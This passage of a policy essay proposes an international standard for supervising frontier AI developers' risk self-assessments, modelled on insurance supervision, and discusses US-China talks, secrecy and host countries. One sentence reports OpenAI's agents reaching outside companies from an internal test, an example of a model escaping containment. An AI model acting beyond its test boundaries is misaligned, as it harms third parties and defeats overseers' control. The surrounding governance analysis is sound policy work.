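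| Reputation | The FATF lists countries with weak controls | Published grades | Works only if investors, customers or voters care |

The threat of losing market access works in aviation because a small country's airline needs American airports more than the United States needs the airline. In AI, other countries would most want to influence the United States. Suppose it stayed outside the system and the EU banned products made with uncertified AI. A German carmaker whose engineers write software with an American model would have to find another model or stop selling cars at home. The ban would hurt EU companies so much that Washington might not believe the threat. Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing it, because a finished car might not show which model helped write its software.

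To offer China better chips in return for good AI supervision, the United States would have to give up export limits that it maintains for military and commercial reasons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called "second tier". He also said that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own. Trager and colleagues seem to accept that this policy limits the offer, since they treat certification as a necessary but not sufficient condition for receiving chips.

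These levers could still work on countries with neither leading developers nor their own advanced chips. They may also last once enough large markets have joined. Under one version of the proposal, a country would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a violator would then be the default, and a government would have to change its law to spare one. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one key state left, others might follow.

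A state may also adopt the standard for the protection it offers. A model that escapes in one country can damage computers in another. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached outside companies from an internal test. Even a government that opposes regulation at home therefore has an interest in how carefully its rivals run such tests. A developer that has to report the same incident to four authorities under four deadlines might also prefer a common standard, though it would probably want that standard to replace the existing rules rather than add to them.

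### The positions of governments and developers

In May 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the first session took place before Xi visited Washington in late September, although Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public. At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next session was due by November.

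The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of even the name of their AI talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected "the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to a common standard for self-assessment, and the ORSA also began as advice. But Bessent added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI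 Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing.

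Bessent also reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a text to compare with a country's law or practice, an assessor would have nothing to grade.

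During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. This is hard to reconcile with a body that certifies countries, though perhaps less so with a voluntary association of supervisors that cannot make law. His position on guardrails changed within two months and may change again. After the midterm elections, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Trump and Xi have another chance to agree on details in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

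China speaks more warmly of international cooperation. In May, its foreign ministry said China and the United States should work together on AI governance. This general support does not establish whether Beijing would let foreign assessors examine how its officials review a Chinese developer. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits.

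The EU would have to change least, because its AI Act and Code of Practice already contain most of what a self-assessment standard would require. It would be more likely to object to a weak standard than to a strict one, since American developers could cite a weak international standard as a reason to relax the European rules.

Developers have supported international governance in general terms. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made statements on its importance in 2023, according to Trager and colleagues, and two of that proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Their reactions to specific duties vary. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code but later signed the White House accord, which allows for compulsory controls only under American law. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligent systems.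 His appeal to researchers to leave the "default path" is weak evidence that Meta would accept an international standard.

### Outside grading and secrecy

Even countries that must undergo an FSAP can refuse a graded assessment of their insurance supervision. In AI, governments would also have trade secrets and national security as reasons to refuse.

An assessor has to see some of a supervisor's work to grade its practice. In insurance, assessors can read confidential files if the supervisor agrees. A leaked ORSA might embarrass an insurer or help its competitors, while a leaked AI assessment could reveal how to get past a model's safeguards or how the developer trained it. Trager and colleagues note that countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They see two ways AI secrets could leak, through staff who learn them at work and through copying of stored data.

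Their main answer is to have each company's home government inspect it. The international assessors would grade the government without needing access to the models. This reduces the danger considerably, but it makes the supervisor's practice harder to judge. Suppose a supervisor has received twelve self-assessments in a year. An assessor picks three and reads the correspondence about them, from which the supervisor has removed the technical details. The assessor can see that the supervisor asked 40 questions about one of them, waited five weeks for answers and ordered two changes. If the other two files contain only a receipt, that is a bad sign. But without the technical details, the assessor can't judge whether the 40 questions were the right ones.

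National security exclusions would also limit what the grade covers. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that companies supply exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample, and notes that governments often keep their rules for these uses secret, so an outsider cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. A country could get a good grade for supervising a developer's commercial products while the developer adapted the same model for the army under rules that no assessor had seen.

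Trager and colleagues would accept this limit and begin with civilian AI. They argue that arms control is slow and that private companies do most of the advanced work. By their figures, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. Experience with civilian rules might later help with military ones.

States have accepted outside grading in other sensitive fields. ICAO's audits can identify serious weaknesses in a country's oversight of its airlines, and the agency can organise help. After its 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. Rivals may also accept grading if they all have to undergo it. American officials made this argument as part of their case for the FSAP, and it could also apply to China and AI.

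But the great powers share an interest in safe aviation, while in AI each suspects the other of seeking an advantage. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them in cyberattacks. His government would probably not trust a Chinese assessor with an American developer's files, and Beijing has similar reasons for caution. Both might accept assessors from third countries, such as Singapore or Kenya, if those assessors had enough technical knowledge.

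### The pace of revision

The IAIS revised Principle 16 in 2019 and most recently in 2024, and even the limited 2024 changes took nine months from draft to adoption. AI developers move faster. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by October OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Numerical thresholds become outdated fastest. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested licences for models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and said that regulators would need to adjust the figure over time. The EU's current threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. Trager and colleagues also reported that model size had been doubling every ten months. At that rate, models grow 64-fold in five years, roughly the interval between the last two revisions of Principle 16.

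A duty to assess risks goes out of date more slowly than the tests a developer uses to carry it out. "The supervisor requires the developer to assess its risks regularly" would make as much sense in 2030 as in 2026. An AI body could therefore put the lasting duties in its standards and the testing methods in guidance. It would have to revise that guidance faster than the IAIS does through its general meeting, so a technical committee could update it every few months with help from the network of institutes.

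The drawback is that assessors do not grade guidance. A country might require developers to assess themselves but let them use a two-year-old hacking test that gives every new model the same result. To prevent this, a standard could require the supervisor to keep its testing methods up to date and explain any departure from the current guidance. The assessor would then grade whether the supervisor had done so.

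National law adds a further delay, as Bermuda's late ComFrame rules show. A country could save time by letting its supervisor make detailed rules, as New York has done for its new AI office. It could also write a law that refers to the latest version of the international standard, but many legislators would object to letting a foreign committee change their country's law.

### A few host countries

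Frontier AI is concentrated in fewer countries than international insurance, whose largest groups come from 19 jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues list private AI investment in fifteen countries for 2022, and the United States and China received about 70% of the total. If neither took part, an assessor could grade every other country and still learn little about how most frontier developers assess their risks.

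The United States may become an even more important host of data centres. On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad and announced penalties for those that try. If he follows through, other governments will have less direct control over the computers that run American models.

There are still reasons to include countries with no frontier developer. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a company in one of these countries can use a very capable model, or a stolen copy of one, to do harm. Developers may also move to these countries or open laboratories there. Countries that only use the models have an interest in reading the grades too.

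Countries do not all need the same assessment, though. An AI body could do as the IAIS does with ComFrame, grading the few host countries on the whole standard and the rest on only part of it, such as whether companies must report serious incidents. This would cost much less than 200 full assessments.

The host countries would want more say in return. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with seats that can change hands as other countries catch up. They add that less advanced countries will be wary of being excluded from decisions about a technology that affects them too. All IAIS members sit in its General Meeting, but a country without large insurers has less at stake.

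### A design copied from the IAIS

The graded part of an AI standard could be much shorter than Principle 16. Six standards would cover the essentials:

1. The law names a supervisor and gives it the power to order changes, including a halt to a test, a training run or a release.
2. The supervisor requires each frontier developer to assess its severe risks at least once a year and after any major change, including risks from models it uses only internally.
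3. The developer's board approves the assessment and sets limits on risk in advance.
4. The assessment covers models that the developer plans to train in the next year, and includes a reverse stress test.
5. Someone independent, whom the developer does not choose, reviews the assessment.
6. The supervisor reviews it too, and records what it asked the developer to change.

Guidance would cover everything else, such as which tests to use and how to describe risks that nobody can quantify. The AI standards leave out "as necessary", a phrase that has made several standards in Principle 16 hard to grade. Developers would probably object most to the fifth standard, since they now usually choose and pay their assessors. The American government would resist the first because it would give an official the power to stop a company's research, a power that none of the three state laws clearly grants.

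Large developers would have extra duties, as IAIGs do under ComFrame. California's threshold, which combines training compute and revenue, could be a starting point. Developers above it might need to complete a new assessment every quarter and regularly practice stopping a test. The body would have to review the threshold every year, and supervisors should be able to apply the extra duties to a smaller company with an unusually dangerous model. Companies just above the threshold would complain that competitors just below it avoid these duties. Chinese developers that release their models for anyone to download might be hard to classify, because their revenue can be small even if their models are widely used.

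Each developer would have one lead supervisor, normally in its home country, which would assess the whole company and share its conclusions with other supervisors. A Chinese developer's lead supervisor would be a Chinese authority, and the American government would have to decide how much to trust its conclusions. California, New York and the federal government could all claim the role for an American developer. The EU would be unlikely to suspend the AI Office's powers over models sold in Europe. The AI Office could keep those powers and still rely on the lead supervisor's work when it trusts that work, as a local supervisor can under ComFrame.

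The AI Office and New York's new office could first test the arrangement on a developer both already oversee. They might begin by investigating serious incidents together.

The Hiroshima participants' opposition to any ranking suggests that published grades would meet the most resistance. A modest first step would be a public table showing which countries legally require frontier developers to assess themselves, who reviews the assessments, and whether the reviewer can order changes. Most of this is in published law, so assessors could compile it without company secrets or government permission. In countries that agree, assessors could later grade how the law is applied in practice. Until then, countries with good laws but inactive supervisors would look better in the table than they should.
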